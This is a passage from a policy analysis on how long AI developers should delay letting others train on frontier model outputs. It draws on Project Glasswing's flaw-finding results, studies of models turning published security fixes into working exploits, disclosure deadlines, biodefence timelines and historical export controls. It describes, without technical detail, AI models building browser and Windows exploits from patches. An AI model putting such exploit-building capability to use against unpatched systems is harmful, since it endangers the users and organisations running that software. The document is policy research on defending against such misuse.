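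The calculation leaves out two opposing effects. Similar models probably find many of the same flaws, so an owner's repairs would cover more of what an attacker finds later. But the owner may not be able to repair everything it finds, and experience in 2026 suggests that this second effect matters more.

### What early access to Mythos achieved

The largest test of a head start so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. It let selected companies and open-source organisations use Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too good at hacking for general release, to find flaws in important software. About 50 partners took part at first. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the number grew to roughly 200, including Amazon, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the project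 began.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the help of Claude Opus 4.6.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, where maintainers are often volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write the fixes. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but that average excludes flaws not yet fixed.

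Anthropic's public counts of flaws of every severity now span just over five months. A post on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) quotes the May count, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November count.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws with a known fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
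| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share fixed doubled. Maintainers fixed 532 flaws in those 164 days, or about three a day. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived. The true figure is probably lower, because some reports are mistaken, many had arrived only recently, and Anthropic can miss a fix that a project doesn't announce.

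At this rate of repair, an owner who finds 90 of 100 flaws repairs only one in eight of them, or about 11. An attacker who later gets the same tool can then use about 80 flaws, instead of the 9 in the earlier example.

Critics think even the published results overstate the project's success. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared this count with the higher figure of 629 and found that VulnCheck had used the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the higher figure includes fixes by maintainers who never answered the report. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and that outsiders can't count the repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products.

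VulnCheck has stronger evidence about the quality of the findings. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data between computers, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had not yet assessed the other nine. According to an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical severity, but maintainers agreed for only 51.3%. Anthropic's claim that 94% of its findings are real applies only to the one-sixth that outside firms have checked.

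VulnCheck also found that attackers had used two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may never have been much use to attackers, or defenders may have fixed the useful ones in time. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic had released too few details for outsiders to judge, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

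Companies that repair their own code move faster than volunteers. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security tool used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Mozilla patched its 271 Firefox bugs in a single release. Willison (2026) quotes Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley: "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports Holley's reasoning that attackers had an advantage because they could spend months on a single bug that no machine could find. If machines make every bug easy to find, that advantage shrinks.

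In November, however, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some may be in code that Mozilla wrote after April. But even a team as capable as Mozilla's apparently has to repeat the search with each stronger model, so defenders have to keep adapting.

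Extra months help only if someone can use them. By October, Anthropic had reports of over 29,000 possible software flaws and had been able to review only about 6,000 (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). It now sends unchecked reports to projects that ask for them, so the maintainers have to do the checking. The group that handles security reports for many JavaScript projects closed for almost three weeks in September and October to give its volunteers a rest. September was still its busiest month so far, according to Gascón's *Newsletter #017* (2026). Paying more people to check and repair flaws might shorten adaptation time more than another month of delay would.

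### From a published fix to an installed one

A fix protects people only after they install it. Until then, it can make them less safe, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to learn what was wrong. This work used to take experts weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. The security company Mandiant found in a 2020 analysis that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

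AI has cut the time it takes to turn a published fix into a working attack to hours. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview 18 fixes for the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. The model wrote working attacks on eight of the flaws in about 12 hours, the first in less than an hour. Mozilla had published these fixes in its source code a median of 19 days before they reached users. The test didn't use the complete browser, which has further protections. Given 21 flaws in Windows, where the source code is secret, Mythos wrote eight working attacks at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

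The same Anthropic researchers collected figures on how long installation takes:

- With Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic service for companies, a fix typically takes seven days to reach 90% of enrolled devices. The service forces a restart on day 11. The researchers consider this faster than most organisations manage.
- Other businesses typically need many weeks or months to fix a flaw.
- Industrial control systems and medical devices can take longer still, because their owners can often update them only at set times or must wait for the manufacturer.

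The last two are general descriptions rather than measurements. Nobody seems to have good current data on how quickly hospitals, water companies or small firms install fixes, though these defenders are the most likely to need a long delay.

By October, an open-weight model could exploit the same gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August, for the Epoch AI study *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026). They tried to imitate an unskilled attacker with only the information available when each version of Firefox came out. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, GLM-5.3 produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attack took 12.

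Those figures make the attack look a little easier than it was. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, including building a test environment and running early trials. The attacks on the newest versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. But no company that offered GLM-5.3 blocked the work, and early test results suggested that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November, might be better at such attacks.

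GLM-5.3 appeared four months after defenders first got Mythos, so the buffer for this kind of attack lasted about four months. A rule against training on Mythos for a year would have made it longer only if GLM-5.3 depended on such training. The best response is a lasting change in how companies publish fixes. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, and Ament and colleagues also suggest keeping security fixes out of public code until they are ready to ship. If an attack takes two days to build and the next update is a week away, users are exposed for about five days, plus the time they take to install the update.

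### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. In October 2026, its developers had to fix two flaws that could let a stranger take control of a web server. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the flaws were more than a decade old. Researchers had noticed them in 2024, but the developers didn't fix them because nobody knew how to exploit them. In 2026, the security company Calif found a way with the help of AI.

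Some attackers started before the fixes came out on 21 October. Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that widespread attempts began shortly after the release. The software supplier Chainguard had shipped the fixes to its customers before the agreed date, and its chief executive said reports of attacks justified shipping early. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) disputes those reports and argues that the decision was wrong because an early fix shows attackers where to look.

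A flaw may not stay secret for long even if everyone keeps to the agreed date. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes a programmer who gave his AI agents only a rough idea of a flaw, and they found it before its fix was public.

Many operators weren't ready to install the fix. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), they spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to check that it had installed properly. Many servers ran outdated versions of PHP. Even so, Whittaker concludes that defenders largely averted a wave of mass break-ins. By December, Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted.

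One emergency is not enough to settle that, but it shows that how long defenders take to adapt depends on preparation that needs no advanced AI. An organisation that keeps a list of its software and installs updates automatically could have been safe within hours. An organisation without such a list might have needed weeks, and a longer release delay would not have given it a reason to make one.

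### What deadlines do

Two years passed between the first discovery of the PHP flaws and their repair. To prevent such waits, security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw privately and set a date for publishing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to release a fix. If the maker meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the fix. Anthropic describes a similar convention of publishing 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the fix if that comes sooner.

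The economists Arora, Telang and Xu studied how long to keep a software vulnerability secret in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a public body sets the period of secrecy, and the software maker then decides when to release a fix. The maker typically takes longer than is best for society because its customers suffer much of the harm from an attack. The public body can therefore reduce total harm by setting a shorter period than the maker would like.

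In a made-up example, each week that a flaw stays open causes $100,000 of expected harm, of which the maker bears only a quarter. A fix costs $1.6 million divided by the number of weeks it takes, so it costs more if the maker hurries.

| Time to fix | Cost of the work | Harm to everyone | Total cost to society | Cost to the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $800,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $850,000 |
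| 4 weeks | $400,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 | $500,000 |
| 8 weeks | $200,000 | $800,000 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| 16 weeks | $100,000 | $1,600,000 | $1,700,000 | $500,000 |

Society does best if the maker fixes the flaw in four weeks, but the maker prefers to take eight. A four-week deadline changes its choice if publication of the unfixed flaw would cost it more than the $100,000 it saves by waiting. A two-week deadline would be too short because rushing the fix would cost more than the harm it prevents.

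Publishing a software flaw appears to speed up its repair. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that once a flaw became public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. The study measured the effect of publication itself, so it is only indirect evidence that the threat of publication makes vendors fix flaws sooner.

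A release delay could also give defenders a deadline. If a bank knew that others could start training on a model on 1 July, it would have a date by which to search its own systems for flaws with that model. An open-ended delay would put less pressure on the bank. But deadlines only speed up people who could work faster and have chosen not to. They can't speed up a volunteer who already has two hundred unread reports, and a hospital may have nobody to assign to the job.

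The conventions also give a rough idea of how long defenders should need to adapt to a better hacking model. Project Zero's full period for one flaw is 120 days. If defenders search with a new model for two months, and the last flaw they find takes the full period, they need about six months. This is a guess for well-staffed organisations, and it is already close to the upper end of the time open-weight models take to catch up.

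### Biological defences

Biology is a much harder case because most of the defences are physical. Toner, who says she is not an expert, lists several possible measures. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers and check orders for dangerous sequences. Governments could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and pay for vaccines or antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. All of these require money, and most also require new laws, factories or years of trials.

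Vaccines can arrive faster than that in an emergency. The first Covid-19 vaccines to complete large trials were authorised about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. But researchers had already studied related viruses for years, and most people had to wait longer for a dose. A vaccine against many viruses would be useful before anyone knew which one to expect, but it is harder to develop.

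A delay of a few months therefore gives defenders only part of the time they need, but it still helps. Suppose that good defences would take five years to build, starting from the model's release. If the dangerous skill becomes widely available after four months, people are exposed for 56 months. If it takes ten months, they are exposed for 50, about a tenth less. That reduction matters if an attack could kill millions of people, but it depends on defenders continuing to build during the extra time. If governments do nothing until the skill spreads, the delay only postpones the danger.

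Early access to the model also matters less in biology than in software. Mozilla needed Mythos to find the flaws that Mythos could find, but a government can buy masks or require DNA screening without any frontier model, so it can start as soon as forecasts are clear. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, since OpenAI had warned that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. If so, the biological buffer began well before the models that anyone would license in 2027.

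This is a reason to treat biology separately when granting training rights. Biological defences take far longer to prepare than any delay a buyer would accept, so a longer delay for every skill would hold up coding and translation for little gain in safety. A developer could instead try to keep dangerous biological skills out of the licensed outputs for much longer, if that is possible.

### Defenders who have to wait

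Delay hurts defenders too. Only two hundred organisations had access to Mythos in the spring of 2026. Small companies, local governments and most open-source projects were among those without it, even though attackers could target them once the largest companies had fixed their own systems.

This is a strong objection to keeping a model private, but a weaker one to delaying training rights, because the model is already on sale during that delay. A hospital can use it to check its software on the first day, even though nobody may train a competing model on its answers yet. The delay holds back attackers who want a copy without safeguards more than it holds back ordinary defenders.

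Waiting would still hurt some defenders, because the safeguards on closed models can block legitimate security work. Anthropic lifts some of its safeguards only for professionals it has verified. Open-weight models avoid that problem. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, but a critic quoted in the same article calls that overstated. Cisco has released open-weight models that look for flaws in code, and companies could probably build better ones if they could train on a frontier model without waiting.

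Developers could reduce this drawback by letting verified security companies train on a model earlier if they keep the resulting tools private. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai had tried something similar with model access, first offering GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Releasing student models openly is harder to justify early on, because a model that finds flaws for a hospital will also find them for an attacker.

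### Adaptation times compared

Most of the known preparation times are for single steps by capable organisations. The figures for whole sectors matter most in choosing a delay, but they are largely guesses.

| Defence | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a fix for a serious open-source flaw found by Mythos | 2 weeks on average | Measured, but only for flaws that had a fix by May 2026 |
| Getting a published Firefox fix to users | 19 days (median) | Measured for 18 fixes from early 2026; updates are now weekly |
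| Installing a Windows fix across a well-run company | 7 to 11 days | Typical schedule of one automatic service |
| Installing fixes in other companies | Many weeks or months | General description, no measurement |
| Clearing the open-source flaws Anthropic has reported | Up to 4 years | Calculated from measured counts, with no new reports |
| Searching and repairing well-staffed software after a new model | About 6 months | Guess, based on disclosure deadlines |
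| Securing medical devices and industrial controls | Several years | Guess |
| Developing a vaccine against a new virus | 11 months to first authorisation | Measured once, for Covid-19 |
| Setting up DNA screening and stockpiles | 1 to 3 years | Guess |
| Developing vaccines that work against many viruses | 5 years or more | Guess |

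## Export controls that kept buyers a set distance behind

Governments have often had to decide how far behind the newest technology a foreign buyer should stay. In the 1990s the United States let rival countries buy ordinary computers but held back the fastest ones, and it later set similar limits on satellite images and AI chips. Under these *export controls*, a seller needs a government licence to send certain goods or information abroad. Most of the rules measure the distance in performance rather than months, but they share a difficulty with the release delay, which is that someone has to keep adjusting the limit as the frontier moves.

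### Powerful computers from 1991 to 2002

From 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, jointly controlled sales of the ten or so fastest models. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, describes how the two countries replaced that list with a performance threshold in 1991. A computer counted as a supercomputer if it could perform 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The United States then raised the threshold seven times. From 1996, the figures below are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

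| Change | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, the threshold rose nearly a thousandfold in eight years. That averages to a doubling about every ten months, but the government left the threshold unchanged for three and a half years after January 1996, then announced five increases in 30 months.

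The distance also depended on the buyer. The 1996 rules sorted countries into four tiers, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003). Close allies needed no licence. In the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, military buyers needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS, and all other buyers needed one above 7,000. Countries in the fourth tier, including Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

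By 2001, a new desktop computer ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, 10 to 30 times the 1991 threshold for a "supercomputer".

Congress worried that presidents were loosening the rules too fast, so it added a waiting period. A defence law for 1998 required American companies to notify the government before selling a third-tier country any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and gave officials ten days to object. The president could raise that notification level, but the change took effect only six months after Congress received a written justification. The justification had to cover whether other countries already sold such computers, what armed forces could do with them, and how those uses would affect national security.

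Computers improved too quickly for this schedule. In July 1999, President Clinton asked to raise the notification level to 6,500 MTOPS. The waiting period ended on 1 February 2000, the same day the administration announced a further rise to 12,500. That increase took effect on 14 August, and 16 days later the administration announced more changes. In October 2000 Congress shortened the notification period to 60 days, and the increase announced in January 2002 took effect that March.

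A six-month wait would work even less well for AI, because open-weight models would usually catch up before it was over.

Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which rival countries secretly obtained and used Western supercomputers during the Cold War. Evasion became easier in the 1990s. After the United States refused several licences for nuclear-related computers, Russia obtained 16 IBM machines anyway and installed them at a weapons laboratory. Russia agreed to move them to a commercial centre in the same town only after two years of talks. In China, a military research institute reportedly bought a Sun Microsystems computer from a Hong Kong distributor that had no export licence. The machine went back to the United States in November 1997.

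American officials also struggled to check how buyers used the computers they had bought legally. By January 2002 they still had about 700 inspections to do in China, although some were of machines no longer fast enough to fall under the controls. And buyers could link several permitted computers into a cluster that exceeded the threshold.

### Between what nobody can control and what is dangerous

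Goodman and colleagues proposed a test for whether any threshold makes sense. It has a lower limit and an upper limit.

The lower limit for the threshold is the most powerful computer that a rival country can get despite the controls. The country may build it at home, or so many companies may sell it through so many dealers that no government can keep track. Setting the threshold below this limit burdens sellers without denying rivals anything more.

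To find the upper limit, the researchers asked people who worked on each dangerous use what the least powerful adequate computer was. They then excluded the uses that a computer at the lower limit could already handle. The least demanding remaining use became the upper limit, because a higher threshold would let rivals buy a computer capable of it.

In mid-1995, the study put the lower limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and forecast how it would rise. One group of military research tasks began at about 7,000 MTOPS. A second group, which included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000.

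| Date | Nobody could control computers up to | Uses that a threshold could still hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | 4,000–5,000 MTOPS | Both groups |
| Late 1996 or 1997 | 7,500 MTOPS | Second group, and the harder tasks in the first |
| Before 2000 | More than 16,000 MTOPS | Only tasks well above the start of either group |

A threshold of 7,000 could therefore remain effective for about two years. Goodman and colleagues recommended reviewing the limits at least once a year. The government chose 7,000 for civilian buyers and left it there until 1999. Its threshold of 2,000 for military buyers was below the lower limit from the start, so by the study's reasoning it covered machines that nobody could control.

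The upper limit was much harder to find than the lower one. For example, the designers of the F-22 fighter used a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer. Machines already beyond control in 1995 were powerful enough for a rival to design a similar aircraft, but the rival lacked the engineering skill and factories. A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that controls were still workable but much weaker. It reported difficulty finding uses that were extremely important, that rival countries would actually pursue, and that a lack of controllable computers would seriously delay.

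By 2002 the government had largely stopped looking for an upper limit. Defense Department officials told GAO that the administration had chosen the figure of 190,000 MTOPS based on the market and what it thought it could control. Computers at or below that speed met 98% of the department's needs.

The same test works for a release delay. The lower limit is the ability of the best open-weight model, and the upper limit is that of the weakest model that would let someone do serious harm. The release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 raised the lower limit to include one dangerous task, turning Firefox's published fixes into attacks. After that, forbidding companies to train on Mythos could not stop people from getting that ability. GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, so a delay might still have protected Chrome's users.

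Each dangerous skill needs its own pair of limits. The upper limits are uncertain because nobody can look up how capable a model must be to help with a pandemic virus, whereas an engineer could name the computer needed for a particular job. The upper limits also fall over time. Goodman and colleagues noted that better software let people do the same job on slower computers, and better tools can likewise let a weaker AI model complete a task that once needed a stronger one.

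### Goods that buyers can get elsewhere

US export rules include a principle called *foreign availability*. If buyers can get comparable goods from other countries in large enough quantities to make an American control ineffective, the control only costs American companies sales. The Commerce Department can formally assess whether goods are available from abroad on that scale.

It did not do one before the last big increase in the export limit for computers. The president justified that increase by saying that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which together approached 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available in early 2002, and he named ten companies that would make them. When GAO asked the ten, only Unisys had such a server in production by May. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans because they saw too little software and too few customers.

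The forecast had come from the computer industry. An industry coalition had asked for the change, and its representatives told officials that such servers would flood the market. Senior Commerce officials said the department lacked the resources for a formal assessment.

The State Department replied that the gaps in the justification didn't matter, because countries could link smaller computers to get the same power. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had found that a cluster was not as good as a single powerful machine, and experts told GAO that a home-made cluster could be harder to run than to build. Still, the increase was probably premature rather than misguided. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 33 countries coordinate such controls, had kept its own threshold at 28,000 MTOPS. It agreed to 190,000 in December 2002, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance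 Computer Update* (2003) records. (The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

Someone would have to make the same judgement if training rights depended on open-weight models catching up. Companies that want those rights would have a reason to say the gap had closed. Z.ai's own comparison for GLM-5.2 showed a much shorter lag than CAISI's tests did, and a regulator that relied on Z.ai's comparison could have granted training rights several months early.

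The 2020 US rule on private imaging satellites applies foreign availability more carefully. NOAA, the agency that licenses these satellites, had first proposed to sort them by how much risk they posed. Companies objected, according to Ground Based Space Matters' *NOAA’s Changes to its Remote Sensing Requirements* (2020), and the agency decided to sort them by what was already on the market. Its final rule, NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), has three tiers:

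- In Tier 1, a satellite's raw images are substantially the same as those from sources that the Commerce Department does not regulate, such as foreign companies.
- In Tier 2, only other American licence holders offer similar images.
- In Tier 3, nobody else offers anything similar.

The heaviest restrictions apply to Tier 3 and are temporary. Breaking Defense reported that the rule initially set them for one year. Twenty-three companies held Tier 3 licences in early 2023, and NOAA eased the restrictions that August. The restrictions expire unless officials find a reason to extend them, so satellite companies do not have to persuade the government to lift them, the way computer companies had to in the 1990s.

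The rule also counts images that a competitor has planned but not yet sold, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership*. Counting planned products is fairly safe for satellites, which take years to build and launch, and the industry can see that work under way. It would be riskier for AI models, because a developer can postpone a promised open-weight release or withhold the weights, and the finished model may perform worse than expected.

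Satellite images are the most like model outputs of all the goods in these rules, because anyone who has one can copy it. But a picture of warships in a harbour loses most of its military value when the ships sail. Training data that teaches a model to attack software stays useful until someone repairs the software, and data that teaches dangerous skills in biology could stay useful for decades. A restriction that expires after a year therefore suits satellite images better than training data for the most dangerous skills.

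### Chips one or two generations old

For a long time, the United States aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of rivals in computer chips. In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called this a "sliding scale" and rejected it, saying the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as fundamental as advanced chips.

Three weeks later the government used fixed performance limits to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised those limits, says the controls are meant to slow work on weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance without unduly interfering with trade.

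Suppose each generation of chips is twice as fast as the one before. Under a sliding scale that keeps a buyer two generations behind, the buyer's chips are always a quarter as fast as the best. Under a fixed limit, they start at a quarter of the best speed, then fall to an eighth and a sixteenth as new generations come out. A release delay is a sliding scale, since buyers of training rights get a better model to train on each time the developer improves its models.

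Fixed limits had the same weakness as MTOPS, which counted a computer's calculations but largely ignored how fast it could move data. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within the limits. *The H20 Problem*, from IFP, a Washington think tank that wanted the chip blocked, points out that the H20 is 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference, which means running a finished model. The government had therefore banned the chip that was better for one kind of work but allowed the one that was better for inference, which also matters for training because reinforcement learning depends on it.

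Taiwan requires its chipmakers' factories abroad to use technology at least one generation older than the best at home. In late 2025, officials described a stricter version with a gap of two generations. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, started making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona around the end of 2024, about two years after it began making more advanced 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan. Taiwan can maintain such a gap because a chip factory takes years to build and needs engineers who know the process.

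The United States returned to something like the sliding scale in December 2025. After a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200. This chip belongs to the Hopper generation, one behind the Blackwell chips that Nvidia was selling elsewhere. Blackwell chips remained off limits to Chinese buyers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that from January the government considered each application separately, subject to security conditions, and charged a 25% tariff on the chips when they passed through the United States on their way from TSMC in Taiwan to China.

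Washington approved sales of H200s to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but few chips arrived at first. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries in July as negligible. Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Around 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, had not approved large-scale imports. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these products to China but did not explain why.

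Most of the H200 chips never arrived, so the decision to allow their sale provides little evidence about whether one generation is the right distance. It does show that the buyer's side can reject the deal. A country that buys older chips still depends on the seller for the next batch, and the seller may change its mind, as Washington has done several times. A company that buys training rights is in a stronger position because it can keep using the teacher's answers once it has collected them, though it would need a new licence to learn from the next model.

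Buyers could also get around the chip limits by renting the newest chips in a data centre in a third country. The United States acted on this only in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The rule requires data centres to have a licence for advanced chips they use to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers there.

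To control chips, a government can try to license the few companies that own large data centres, but a closed model has millions of customers, and every answer gives them possible training data. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that this makes a ban on distillation technically unenforceable. Fedasiuk recommends that the government sanction laboratories that commit large-scale fraud, and expects this to slow Chinese developers rather than stop them. Congress has also considered bills against unauthorised distillation.

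### The AI Diffusion Rule and the best open-weight model

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration extended export controls to AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mainly concerned chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of certain advanced closed models.

The requirement applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. This applied the foreign availability principle, including the lower limit from Goodman and colleagues' test. If a foreign government could download a better model for free, keeping an American company's weaker model from it did nothing for national security.

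At the time, the link to open-weight models made no difference. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models, had used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in training, well below the threshold. But if someone had later published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have become free to export, provided officials judged power by the amount of training. No president would have had to write to Congress first, and the open-weight model could have come from any country.

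Counting operations could make an open-weight model that relied heavily on distillation look far weaker than a closed model of equal ability, and the exemption would then come too late. Test scores would track ability more closely, but the choice of test can move the date by months, as the comparisons of GLM-5.2 showed.

The rule's link between export controls and open-weight models was never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Those complaints were mostly about the limits on chips, so the rescission is not much evidence against linking controls to open-weight models. Indexed rules for training rights would use the same kind of link.

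The Diffusion Rule controlled the export of model weights but not model outputs, so a foreign customer could still have asked a controlled model millions of questions through its developer's service and trained another model on the answers.

### Controlling something that costs nothing to copy

The chip controls work partly by limiting quantity. A company with 10,000 H200s can't train the models it could train with 600,000, and it can't make more of them. Quantity limits are much less effective for model outputs, because outputs can be copied. At roughly four characters per token, the 4 billion tokens that were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 come to 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. If one licensed buyer leaks its collection, any number of others can train on it, and the developer may never know. Limits on how many answers each buyer gets can slow down the first collection,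 but they don't stop others from training on copies of it.

The other big difference is that computers can be recalled. The Sun computer was returned from China, and Russia moved its IBM machines out of the weapons laboratory. Neither remedy was perfect, since the laboratory had used its machines for some time, but both ended the improper use. A model developer can cancel a licence and demand that the buyer delete its data, but it can't confirm that every copy is gone or remove what a published student model has already learned.

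This makes it worse to set a delay too short than too long. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether defenders will need three months or six to prepare for a new hacking skill. If it starts with a six-month delay and defenders are ready after three, it can open training early, or at worst buyers lose three months. If it starts with three months and defenders turn out to need six, the data is already out, and the developer can only set a longer delay for its next model. Officials in the 1990s could correct their mistakes more easily. If they set a threshold too high, they could lower it again, and the computers they had already allowed to be exported were outdated within a few years.

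A delay for a new dangerous skill should therefore start long and get shorter as evidence comes in. This argument applies only while open-weight models lack the skill, which for hacking may be a matter of months. It is also weak for ordinary skills such as translation, where ending the delay too early costs the developer some income but puts nobody in danger.

Generation rules would work poorly for AI models because developers release new versions so often. Nvidia's chip generations are about two years apart, but Claude Fable 5.1 came out 12 weeks after Fable 5, so a rule that allowed training on the previous version would have imposed a delay of only 12 weeks. A delay set in months is also harder to manipulate than one set in generations, which the developer could shorten by giving a small update a new version number or lengthen by calling a major advance an update.

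A common delay would also require every seller to keep to it. During the Cold War, the Western allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, whose members could block one another's sales. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it, cannot do this, and one may sell what another has just refused to sell. AI developers are closer to Wassenaar's members. If Google sold training rights after three months and Anthropic after nine, most buyers would train on Google's model, and Anthropic's extra six months would protect only the skills in which Claude was clearly better.

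## AI models released in stages

AI developers have sometimes widened access to a model step by step to study how people might misuse it before everyone had it. In a *staged release*, a developer can hold back the largest version of a model, limit access to chosen customers, or block some of the model's skills. A release delay would add one more stage, in which others may train on the model's outputs. Past cases give some idea of what developers learn while they wait and why they stop waiting.

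### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on eight million web pages. It could continue almost any opening in fluent English, though even on familiar subjects only about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would not publish the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam. OpenAI also withheld the training data and training code, and published only a version with about a twelfth as many parameters.

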